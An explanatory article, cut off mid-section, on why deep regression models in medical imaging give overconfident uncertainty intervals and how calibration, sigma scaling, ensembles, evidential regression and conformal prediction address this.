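# Overconfident deep regression models and the risk of relying on their uncertainty estimates in medical imaging

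## What a regression model reports and what its uncertainty should mean

In machine learning, regression means predicting a continuous quantity, such as a volume or an age, from other data. In image regression, the data is an image. A deep regression model makes the prediction with a neural network, a large adjustable function fitted to thousands of images with known answers. The trained network can then estimate the quantity for new images. Many of these models also output a measure of uncertainty, usually a range or a standard deviation, so that a doctor can judge how much to trust each estimate.

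### Four measurements and the decisions that follow

The left ventricle is the heart chamber that pumps blood to the body. Cardiologists use ultrasound to estimate its volume at two points in each beat, when it is full and after it has contracted. The ejection fraction is the share of blood expelled between the two. Guidelines tie treatments to fixed ejection fraction values, as Vancheri, Longo and Henein explain in *Left ventricular ejection fraction* (2024). The evidence on drugs is strongest for patients with heart failure and a value of 40% or less. A patient with symptoms whose value is 35% or less despite the best drug treatment becomes a candidate for an implanted defibrillator. Human readings also vary, and the same review advises against treating a variation of up to 10% between two examinations as a real change.

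Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, trained a network called EchoNet to read these quantities directly from ultrasound images of 2,850 patients. Its average error was 13.3 mL for the contracted volume and 20.5 mL for the full volume. Always guessing the average volume would have given errors of 25.4 and 35.4 mL. Later systems do better, and a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, describes automated ejection fraction measurement as consistently approaching expert accuracy.

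Bone age is the maturity of a child's skeleton, which radiologists judge by comparing a hand X-ray with an atlas. Specialists in childhood hormone disorders use it in diagnosis and treatment. Software has estimated bone age in routine care since 2009. One program, BoneXpert, was in use in more than 200 hospitals, according to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022), a study in which the program's maker took part.

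For brain tumours, the number is the tumour's size on MRI. *RANO 2.0* (Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the criteria used in treatment trials for glioma, a common type of brain tumour. Under these criteria, growth of more than 25% in area or more than 40% in volume counts as disease progression. The comparison uses two scans, so it includes the measurement error from each.

The fourth example, from outside medicine, is a model that estimates the asset wealth of African villages from satellite images (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020, *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*). In countries excluded from its training data, the estimates explained about 70% of the variation measured by household surveys. Governments could use maps of these estimates to decide which districts receive aid. *Geographic microtargeting of social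 assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* notes that central governments often lack recent and reliable data on how each family lives.

In all four cases, someone compares the number with a cut-off. A five-point error in ejection fraction is harmless at 65% but may change the treatment at 37%, so the user needs to know how far off the estimate could be.

### Intervals and coverage

The usual way to express this is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The probability is a choice, and 90% is common. Whether the interval deserves its label is something one can count. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, define coverage as the share of cases whose true value falls inside the interval:

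$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $y_i$ is the true value for case $i$, and $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the ends of its interval. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated probability, and overconfident if its coverage is lower.

Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for the ventricular volume of ten patients, and careful measurement later shows that three of the true volumes lie outside their intervals. Coverage is 70%, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on this sample. Ten patients are weak evidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated model would still miss three or more times in ten about 7% of the time. If the model missed 300 times in 1,000 patients, chance would be an implausible explanation, since a calibrated model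 should miss about 100 times, give or take 20.

Coverage can fall short because the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. If a model underestimates every volume by 20 mL on images from a new scanner, an interval of 15 mL either side of its prediction will usually miss the true volume, even if that length was right for the old scanner. Coverage can also be high only because the intervals are too wide to be useful, such as an interval from 0 to 500 mL that would contain nearly every patient's volume. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore also record interval length, and prefer the one of two methods with shorter intervals only when both are calibrated.

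Martin and colleagues define true bone age, the "true value" in the formula, as the average rating of very many experts, but most training images have only one rating. In two studies they cite, raters who looked at the same X-ray differed with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.68 years. An interval wide enough to contain 90% of single ratings will contain well over 90% of averaged ones, so a coverage figure means little unless one knows which kind of label was used to calculate it.

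### Two sources of uncertainty

Disagreement between raters is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data themselves. Collecting more images does not remove it. It can be constant, or it can vary from image to image, as when a blurred ultrasound makes the chamber wall hard to trace. In the data Yeh and colleagues used, the survey organisers had deliberately added such noise by randomly displacing each village's recorded position to protect privacy, so the satellite image and wealth label did not quite match.

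Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. Many networks could fit the same data equally well but disagree about an image unlike the training images. More data of the right kind reduces this uncertainty. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, name data from outside the training distribution as its most common cause.

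The distinction matters in practice because a network can learn the amount of noise from the scatter of its training labels, but it cannot learn from those labels how wrong it will be on data unlike its training set. Its uncertainty estimate may therefore be correct about the noise but leave out this second source of error.

### How the data in use come to differ

"Somewhere else" covers several kinds of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to train and calibrate a model and the data it receives in use.

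An X-ray can look unusual even when the child in it is not, because some of the settings hospitals use to process X-rays sharpen edges heavily. The bone-age software BoneXpert measures edge sharpness on a scale where ordinary film images score between 5 and 6.5, and it refuses to rate an image above 13. Martin and colleagues found that it rejected 80 images for this reason among the 14,036 that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a 2017 contest.

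Intervals can become overconfident when the patient population changes, even if the software and X-ray machine stay the same. In a Los Angeles collection of healthy children, Martin and colleagues found a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.75 years for African-American girls, against 0.48 to 0.52 for girls of the three other ethnic groups. By a rough calculation that assumes errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, a fixed range of 0.94 years either side of the estimate covers about 90% of all these girls but only about 79% of the African-American girls. The intervals would therefore be overconfident at a clinic that served mostly this group. Training sets make such gaps likely. *Multi-Branch Attention Learning for Bone Age Assessment with Ambiguous Label* describes the existing bone-age collections as mainly of Western children and adds one of 4,526 images from China.

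The third kind concerns the range of the target, the value that the model has to predict. *Chronological Age Assessment in Young Individuals Using Bone Age Assessment Staging* reports that only 94 of the 12,612 images in the RSNA data came from people aged 18 or 19, although these ages carry legal weight. A model trained on that data has very few examples at the top of the age range. Gustafsson and colleagues created a similar gap artificially in heart data, using images of contracted ventricles for training and images of full, larger ventricles for testing.

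In practice, moving a model to a new setting tends to combine these changes. If a children's hospital adopts a program designed for adult hearts, the images will show smaller chambers and come from a different population, and the scanner settings will probably differ too.

### Ranking errors and stating their size

Researchers score uncertainty estimates in several ways, and a model can do very well on one score and badly on another. The main difference is whether a score measures the order of the uncertainties or their size.

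Sparsification is a test of order. One removes the cases with the highest stated uncertainty first and recomputes the average error on those that remain. If the uncertainties are informative, the average falls steadily. The best possible curve comes from removing the cases with the largest actual errors first, and the area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues write it as

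$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}(S_U(\alpha)) - \text{MAE}(S_E(\alpha))}{\text{MAE}(S)}\, d\alpha$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error and $S$ the whole test set. $S_U(\alpha)$ is what remains after removing the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest stated uncertainty, and $S_E(\alpha)$ what remains after removing the fraction with the largest errors. Zero is perfect. Spearman's rank correlation also tests order, by correlating the ranks of the uncertainties with the ranks of the errors.

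If a model's errors are normally distributed and its stated standard deviations are exactly right, halving those standard deviations makes its intervals half as long. The cases stay in the same order of uncertainty, so any score that depends only on that order is unchanged.

| Score | What it measures | Effect of halving every standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | Share of true values inside | Falls from 90% to 59% |
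| Calibration error | Gap between stated and observed frequencies over many probability levels | Rises from zero |
| Negative log-likelihood | How little probability the model gave to the true values | Rises by 0.81 per case |
| AUSE | Order, with large errors weighing more | None |
| Spearman correlation | Order by rank only | None |

Gustafsson and colleagues chose coverage as their main score because a model can have perfect sparsification while consistently understating its uncertainty. They measure coverage at one probability level, rather than averaging over many as calibration error does, because users in practice pick one level and expect it to hold. However, coverage doesn't measure whether the uncertainty identifies which patients to check, since a model that gives every patient the same interval can still be calibrated on average.

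Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared the other four scores in the table on small artificial datasets, where they knew the true distribution and could score it alongside the models. They trained both an ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, a type of network that can represent several separate likely values for one input.

In the most telling dataset, the answer for each input lay, with equal chance, on an upper or a lower curve. The ensemble cannot represent two curves, so it predicted the midpoint, where there was hardly any data, and put a wide uncertainty band around it. Its AUSE was 0.007, almost perfect and far better than the 0.518 of the true distribution. The AUSE was so low because the error at each input was roughly the distance from the midpoint to a curve, and the width of the band followed that distance. The poor fit showed up in the calibration error and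 likelihood. The ensemble's calibration error was 0.023, against 0.002 for the energy-based model, which had fit both curves.

Another dataset had a gap in the training inputs that the test data filled, creating a small distribution shift. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.60, close to the true distribution's 0.55, but its negative log-likelihood was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. The ensemble had assigned almost no probability to the correct answers in the gap, and AUSE alone would not have revealed this failure.

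They also tested a network that estimates depth from paired camera images. As they added more noise to the images, the average prediction error grew from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099 and calibration error from 0.266 to 0.169. A better uncertainty score therefore does not imply a better prediction, so accuracy has to be reported separately.

They recommend calibration error as the most stable and interpretable score, AUSE for judging how well uncertainty points to large errors, and likelihood for assessing the shape of the whole predicted distribution. They advise against Spearman correlation, which was near zero almost everywhere, a result that is hard to interpret.

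On the two-branch data, the ensemble's AUSE was near zero, so its ordering of the cases almost matched the ordering by error. The rank correlation should therefore be close to one, but the paper reports −0.04. Either the calculation differs from the usual one or it contains a mistake, so the case against Spearman is weaker than it looks. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) prefers Spearman because a more accurate model can get a lower sparsification error without better uncertainty estimates. The formula above partly addresses that objection by dividing by the overall error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out that AUSE penalises misplaced large errors more heavily, and those are the errors that matter in a clinic.

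In practice, the test set may also be too small for the scores to be reliable. In experiments by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the scores stabilized only beyond about 1,000 test cases. That figure is a rough guide because it comes from a single artificial dataset, but the standard RSNA test set for bone age has only 200 images.

### When a wrong interval is worse than none

Suppose a model estimates a patient's ejection fraction at 42%, with a 90% interval from 38% to 46%. The whole interval lies above the 35% threshold for a defibrillator, so the cardiologist sees no need to confirm the estimate with an MRI scan. But suppose the model's errors follow a normal curve and average 7 points, as Ghorbani and colleagues reported for EchoNet. A calibrated 90% interval would then run from about 28% to 56%, crossing the threshold. The model's narrower interval would contain the true value only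 about a third of the time.

If the model had given only the 42% estimate, the cardiologist would have applied the usual caution about ultrasound readings and might well have ordered the scan, but the interval removed the reason to check. Gustafsson and colleagues argue more generally that occasionally overconfident uncertainty estimates may create a "false sense of security" and leave a model less fit for safety-critical use than one with no uncertainty estimate. For the same reason, they prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, since excess width mostly leads to unnecessary checking.

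An overconfident model may still rank its cases well by uncertainty. A hospital could then ignore the stated widths and send the tenth of patients with the longest intervals for review. This works as long as the ranking holds on new data, but it does not help patients whose intervals are short and wrong. The amount of harm also depends on what clinicians do when they see a narrow interval. Gustafsson and colleagues make an argument about this but did not test it, since their experiments measured coverage on images and involved no clinicians.

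## Why trained networks understate their own errors

A network learns both to predict and to estimate its uncertainty by adjusting its parameters to lower a score, called the loss, on images with known answers. Its uncertainty estimates therefore reflect its errors on those images, which are usually smaller than its errors on new patients.

### Four ways to produce an interval

The most common method assumes that the true value follows a normal, or Gaussian, curve around the prediction. For image $i$ the network outputs a prediction $\hat y_i$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$. The loss over $m$ training images is the negative log-likelihood which, leaving out a constant, is

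$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma_i^2\right]$$

The 90% interval is then $\hat y_i \pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma_i$. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) calls this the de facto standard and notes its known tendency to give overconfident variances.

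One term in the loss penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted standard deviation, and the other penalises large standard deviations. If a prediction is wrong by 10 mL, a standard deviation of 5 mL adds 3.61 to the loss and one of 20 mL adds 3.12. The lowest value, 2.80, occurs when the standard deviation is exactly 10 mL, the size of the error.

Quantile regression does without the normal curve. The network outputs the two ends of the interval directly, one meant to have 5% of true values below it and the other 95%. For a quantile level $\tau$ and an output $q$, training minimises the pinball loss:

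$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.05$, an output 1 mL above the true value adds 0.95 to the loss, and an output 1 mL below it adds only 0.05. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels lies below the output $q$. Raising $q$ slightly adds 0.95 per mL to the loss for each of those labels and lowers it by 0.05 per mL for each of the others, so the loss is lowest where $0.95p = 0.05(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.05$. Unlike a Gaussian interval, a quantile interval can be longer on one side of the likely value than on the other.

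Monte Carlo dropout adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In the Monte Carlo version, developers leave dropout on after training and run each new image through the network many times. Different units are off each time, so the predictions vary, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

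A deep ensemble gets its spread from several networks, trained separately from different random starting points. If $M$ is the number of networks (or, for dropout, the number of runs), both methods usually combine the outputs as

$$\hat\Sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\hat\sigma_k^2}_{\text{average variance}}$$

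where $\bar y$ is the average prediction. Suppose five networks put a ventricular volume at 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 mL, each with a standard deviation of 6 mL. The disagreement is 8 and the average variance is 36, so the total is 44 and the combined standard deviation 6.6 mL. The 90% interval is 100 ± 10.9 mL, only 1 mL wider on each side than it would be if the networks agreed perfectly.

### The fitted variance follows the training error

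The 10 mL example above holds in general. Setting the derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to $\hat\sigma_i^2$ to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma_i^2=(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

so the variance that minimises the loss for a training image is that image's own squared error. This would work well if training errors were typical of errors on new images. But a network with millions of parameters can also fit the accidental noise in its training labels, which is known as overfitting. Its training errors then shrink, and the fitted variance shrinks with them. If the network could match every label exactly, the loss would keep falling as the variance approached zero.

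Linear regression has the same problem in a simpler form, and its size can be calculated. When a model with $p$ coefficients is fitted to $n$ cases whose labels contain noise of variance $v$, its average squared error is about $v(1-p/n)$ on those cases but about $v(1+p/n)$ on fresh labels for the same inputs. With 100 coefficients and 200 cases, the new squared error is three times the training one. Intervals based on the training error are then too short by a factor of 1.73, and a nominal 90% interval covers about 66% of new values. Deep networks do not follow this formula, but their training error is also lower than their error on new data.

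In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) found that the predicted variance fell below the squared error on unseen images as training went on. Stopping at around the 50th pass through the data would have kept the two about equal, but the predictions were still getting more accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate version of the network therefore tends to pick an overconfident one.

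Changing the loss does not remove the problem. The pinball loss puts 5% of the *training* labels below the lower curve, and a flexible network can fit its curves too closely to those labels. An ensemble averages the variances its networks predict, each of which is too small, and the disagreement term may not be large enough to compensate.

### Correcting the widths with one factor

The simplest repair is to measure how far the stated standard deviations fall short and multiply them all by the same number. This is σ scaling. It needs a calibration set, meaning labelled cases kept out of training. Replacing $\hat\sigma_i$ by $s\hat\sigma_i$ in the Gaussian loss, with the network fixed, leaves a function of $s$ alone:

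$$\mathcal{L}(s)=m\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $m$ counts the calibration cases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the factor directly:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}}$$

In words, one divides each error by its stated standard deviation, squares the results, averages them and takes the square root. Five invented patients are enough to show the calculation:

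| Patient | Error (mL) | Stated standard deviation (mL) | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | −24 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The squares average 4, so $s=2$ and every interval doubles in length. The original 90% intervals missed the first two patients, but the doubled ones contain all five. Because the errors are squared, a few large ones can largely determine $s$. For example, $s$ would also be 2 if four patients had errors of one standard deviation and the fifth had an error of four, although the original intervals would have missed only the fifth. A real calibration set needs far more than five cases.

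Laves and colleagues applied the method to four medical tasks. These were estimating the proportion of tumour cells in breast tissue, bone age from the RSNA hand images (which the paper describes as CT scans, though they are X-rays), the position of a surgical instrument in video, and the position and angle of a needle in 3D optical scans. For each task they trained three widely used network designs with a Gaussian output and dropout, ran every test image 25 times, and averaged results over five repetitions. The last three columns give the fitted factors:

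| Task | Training / calibration / test images | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 1,379 / 600 / 600 | 2.37 | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| Bone age | 6,811 / 2,000 / 4,000 | 1.40 | 2.54 | 3.98 |
| Instrument position | 4,483 / 2,248 / 2,253 | 3.50 | 2.57 | 1.79 |
| Needle position | 3,300 / 850 / 850 | 2.14 | 1.26 | 1.94 |

All twelve factors in the table are above 1, so every network understated its errors, even though these factors include the disagreement between dropout runs. When that disagreement was left out, every factor was higher, ranging from 1.46 to 6.07.

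For the DenseNet bone-age model, the nominal 90% interval contained only about 50% of the true values before recalibration, even though no new hospital or scanner was involved. This fits the model's factor of 2.54, since normally distributed errors 2.54 times as large as stated would give 48% coverage. By the same calculation, the lowest and highest factors in the table correspond to coverage of about 81% and 32%.

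The correction factors also vary without much pattern. EfficientNet needed the largest correction for bone age and the smallest for instrument position, so a factor found for one model is little help in predicting the factor for another.

After recalibration, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of test values in every case, but some intervals at lower probability levels became too wide. Adjusting the widths with a single number can correct every level only if the errors follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by setting the width from the ranked errors on the calibration data.

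Laves and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction, a small network trained to adjust the uncertainties. It did about as well as scaling by a single factor on the three larger datasets but overfitted on the breast tissue dataset, where DenseNet's average gap between predicted and observed squared error rose from 0.11% to 0.36%. Scaling by a single factor also raised the gap, to 0.15%, so recalibration can slightly worsen a model that is already close to calibrated. Laves and colleagues also used the calibration images to decide when to stop training. A hospital copying the procedure would do better to use a separate set of images for each purpose.

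### Hard cases that the Gaussian loss neglects

Scaling changes none of the predictions. This protects accuracy, but it also leaves in place any harm that the Gaussian loss did to the predictions during training, which is the subject of Seitzer and colleagues' paper. Training moves each prediction in proportion to the gradient of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat y_i}=\frac{\hat y_i-y_i}{\hat\sigma_i^2}$$

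Once the predicted variance has adjusted to match the squared error, the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted mean has size 1 divided by the error. A case that is wrong by 2 mL then has ten times the influence of one that is wrong by 20 mL, whereas under ordinary squared-error training the larger error would have more influence. A poorly fitted case therefore gets a large variance, which reduces its influence, and the fit stays poor.

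Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a sine wave with very little noise, which any such network should be able to learn. After ten million updates, the network trained on the Gaussian loss still fitted part of the curve poorly, whereas training on squared error reached the best fit in a hundred thousand updates. In the poorly fitted region, the effective weight of a data point had fallen to about a hundredth of what equal weighting would give.

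In a simulation of a sliding object, the cases the network neglected were the most important ones, because they recorded the object's physical interactions. None of the data were medical, but the same arithmetic would apply to X-rays of children with a rare bone disease if a network found them hard to fit. The network could treat these X-rays as noisy and stop improving on them. Its intervals for them would be wide on the training data, so accuracy would suffer more than coverage.

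A remedy called β-NLL multiplies each case's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some weight to the hard cases. With the recommended setting, the typical error in the sliding-object task fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The uncertainty estimates did not always improve along with the predictions. In a test of depth estimation from photographs of rooms, the error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50.

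### Images unlike the training data

A calibration set from the same source as the training images can reveal overconfidence caused by overfitting, but not how the model behaves on other kinds of images. Laves and colleagues tested the DenseNet bone-age model on such images, altering the contrast of the hand images for a moderate shift and using slides of breast tissue for a severe one.

Breast tissue has no bone age, so a useful uncertainty estimate should have been very large, but the recalibrated dropout uncertainty rose only slightly. The uncertainty from an ensemble of five DenseNets rose more on the slides, although the two methods gave similar results on the contrast-altered images.

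Recalibration could not have helped here, because σ scaling multiplies the uncertainty of a tissue slide by the same factor as that of a hand X-ray. In the same paper, rejecting uncertain bone-age predictions steadily reduced the error with scaled dropout, but at first increased it with the ensemble. Scaling does not change how cases rank by uncertainty, so dropout's advantage must come from how it ranked them, and not from the better calibration that Laves and colleagues credit.

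A deeper problem is that the loss is computed only on training images. Two networks that give identical outputs for every training X-ray would have the same training loss, even if one predicted a standard deviation of 5 months and the other 50 for an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine. The value predicted for such an X-ray depends on how the network extrapolates. The same is true of the interval ends in quantile regression.

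Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe feature collapse, in which a network discards image details that did not help with its training task. An unfamiliar image can then have nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one, and any variance computed from that representation will look normal too. They tested several methods that prevent this collapse and then measure how unusual the representation is. The methods detected foreign images well, but under realistic shifts in the data their uncertainty tracked performance considerably less well than that of Monte Carlo dropout. The tests covered image classification and segmentation, not regression.

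Ensembles have a separate weakness, which a little algebra makes visible. Write the prediction of network $k$ as

$$\hat y_k = y + c + e_k$$

where $c$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_k$ is the part peculiar to one of them. The disagreement term measures the spread of the $e_k$. The shared error cancels when one subtracts the average prediction, so it has no effect on the interval at all. If all the networks share a 20 mL error on a new scanner, while their individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 mL and each states 5 mL, the 90% interval reaches only about 10 mL either side of the prediction. Networks with the same design and the same training images have many chances to share an error.

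Using a wider range of networks is a natural response, but it can give worse results than a single ordinary network on images that differ from the training data. A Bayesian neural network in principle averages over all parameter settings, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by a prior, which is a starting assumption about likely values. Dropout and ensembles are often presented as approximations to this that need little computation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested a much closer approximation that needs far more computation. On small photographs with heavy pixelation, this Bayesian network classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the ordinary one. On clean photographs, the Bayesian network was ahead by more than five points.

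Izmailov and colleagues begin their explanation with pixels that are black in every training image, such as the corners of scanned digits. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero, so the data contain no information about these weights. Bayesian averaging therefore leaves them at random values drawn from the prior. When noise at test time makes the corners grey, the random weights begin to affect the prediction. Ordinary training includes a penalty that pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the grey corners. They proved the same result for any fixed linear relationship among the pixels, of which black corners are the simplest case.

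This is also why ensembles and dropout hold up better in their tests, since both stay close to ordinary training. But this protection can hide uncertainty, because if every network in an ensemble ignores a region of the image, nothing that appears there can make their predictions differ. Ultrasound images also have black corners, and an unfamiliar marking there could fail to widen an ensemble's interval. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Izmailov and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not regression intervals. They also proposed a prior that keeps the unused weights small, which recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all.

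### The dispute over evidential regression

Ensembles and dropout both need several predictions for each image. Evidential regression, which Alexander Amini and colleagues proposed in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), promises both kinds of uncertainty from one network and one prediction. As the review *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, the method begins with the usual normal curve of mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and then treats those two quantities as uncertain themselves:

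$$\mu\sim\mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(a,b)$$

The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $a$ and $b$. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the aleatoric variance is $b/(a-1)$. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, which acts as a count of the evidence for the prediction.

Training labels do not determine $\nu$. Averaging over the possible values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a probability for each label that depends on $b$ and $\nu$ only through $b(1+\nu)/\nu$. For example, when $a=3$, the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 2 if $\nu=1$ and $b=4$, but 3.2 and 0.8 if $\nu=4$ and $b=6.4$. Since $b(1+\nu)/\nu$ equals 8 in both cases, each possible label has the same likelihood under either setting, and we cannot determine from any amount of data which split is right. The split is instead set by an extra penalty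 in the loss, which reduces the evidence where the training error is large.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this. According to the summary in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), the type of loss that evidential regression uses has no unique best solution. An alternative loss, without a penalty, has its optimum at a single point, which means zero epistemic uncertainty.

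Others argue that no choice of loss will solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses available at the time do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Some losses for ordinary probabilities are lowest, on average, when the stated probabilities are true, but *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no equivalent for uncertainty about probabilities. This is probably because each training case supplies a single outcome and never the distribution behind it. Any estimate of that uncertainty would then need a prior, which would partly determine the result.

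Supporters of deep evidential regression can point to successful uses in chemistry, which the review of atomistic models cites. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) attributes this apparent success to the way the outputs converge during training. It also objects that people had recommended the method for medical use after only simple demonstrations with one input variable. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) finds that where the predicted uncertainty is very high, the gradient shrinks to zero and the network stops learning from those cases. The paper adds a term that restores the gradient, but this does not settle how to divide the variance.

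The critics make the stronger case about the size of the epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues describe it as relative rather than absolute, so it may still help to rank cases. Researchers need to test experimentally whether it ranks them well on each task.

### Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping

A more recent proposal avoids both repeated predictions and assumptions about the shape of the errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, have the network predict a set of numbers as an arrow, with a length $R$ and a direction $d$. The true direction always has length exactly 1, but the network's output $\hat d$ need not. When similar inputs have labels pointing in different directions, the network learns their average, and an average of differing directions is shorter than 1. The uncertainty score measures the departure:

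$$u=\hat R\,\big|\,\|\hat d\|-1\,\big|$$

Choi and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at least about the score $u$, as long as the error in the length is comparatively small. A high score therefore indicates a bad prediction, but the error can also be large when the score is low, because the result gives only a lower bound.

The regression experiments covered depth estimation from photographs of rooms, measurements of etched holes in semiconductor wafers, and six small public datasets. None of the data were medical images. In the first two experiments, every method's uncertainty was rescaled on held-out data. In the depth test, with noise added to the photographs, the new score correlated at 0.49 with the actual error, compared with 0.24 for an ensemble, 0.19 for dropout and 0.11 for evidential regression. On the wafers, the correlation was 0.84 for the new score, 0.32 for the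 ensemble and −0.25 for evidential regression.

The new method had worse coverage than the others. In the depth test, intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the prediction should have contained 95% of the true values, but they contained 88% with the new method and 90% to 93% with the others. At three standard deviations, where the target is 99.7%, the new method reached 92% and the others 96% to 99%. Its depth predictions were also less accurate. According to the abstract, the method matches or surpasses ensembles and evidential approaches, but on these two tasks that is true of how well it ranks predictions by error, not of the size of its intervals.

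Choi and colleagues added strong noise to the inputs of the six small datasets. The new method's confidence dropped on all six and the ensemble's on about half, while the confidence of dropout and evidential regression hardly changed. However, the new method also made larger errors than the other three methods on four of the datasets. On one of these, which covers power plant output, its typical error was 387, compared with 49 for evidential regression, and an error that large is easier to flag.

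The method handles a single quantity, such as a volume or an age, by writing the number twice and treating the pair as a vector. Because volumes and ages are always positive, this vector points in the same direction for every patient, however noisy the labels, unless developers first shift the values. The proof that the score grows with the noise assumes that the noise in each output is independent, but two copies of one number have the same noise. The paper's main artificial example, a noisy cubic curve, takes both positive and negative values, so it does not test quantities that are always positive, such as ventricular volume.

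## What the conformal guarantee promises and when it lapses

Unlike σ scaling, conformal prediction guarantees that its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, on average, whatever the model and the shape of its errors. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new cases would not change their joint probability. Moving a model to a new hospital can easily violate this assumption.

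### From ranked errors to an interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For 90% intervals it works like this:

1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on $n$ calibration cases that it did not see in training, and record the size of each error, $|y_i-\hat y_i|$.
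3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place $k=\lceil 0.9\,(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $q$.
4. Give each new patient the interval $\hat y\pm q$.

With 100 calibration patients, 0.9 × 101 is 90.9, so the 91st smallest error sets the width. If that error is 17 mL, every new patient gets an interval of 17 mL either side of the prediction. With only eight calibration patients, the rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely long. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration patients.

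If some images are much harder to read than others, giving them all the same interval width makes the intervals for easy images wider than necessary. One remedy is to divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ before sorting, then report $\hat y\pm q\,\hat\sigma$. This resembles σ scaling, but the multiplier $q$ comes directly from the ranked ratios rather than from their mean square and a normal distribution.

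Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start instead from a model that outputs the two ends of an interval, $L$ and $U$, by quantile regression. Their score for a calibration case is

$$E_i=\max\{L_i-y_i,\ y_i-U_i\}$$

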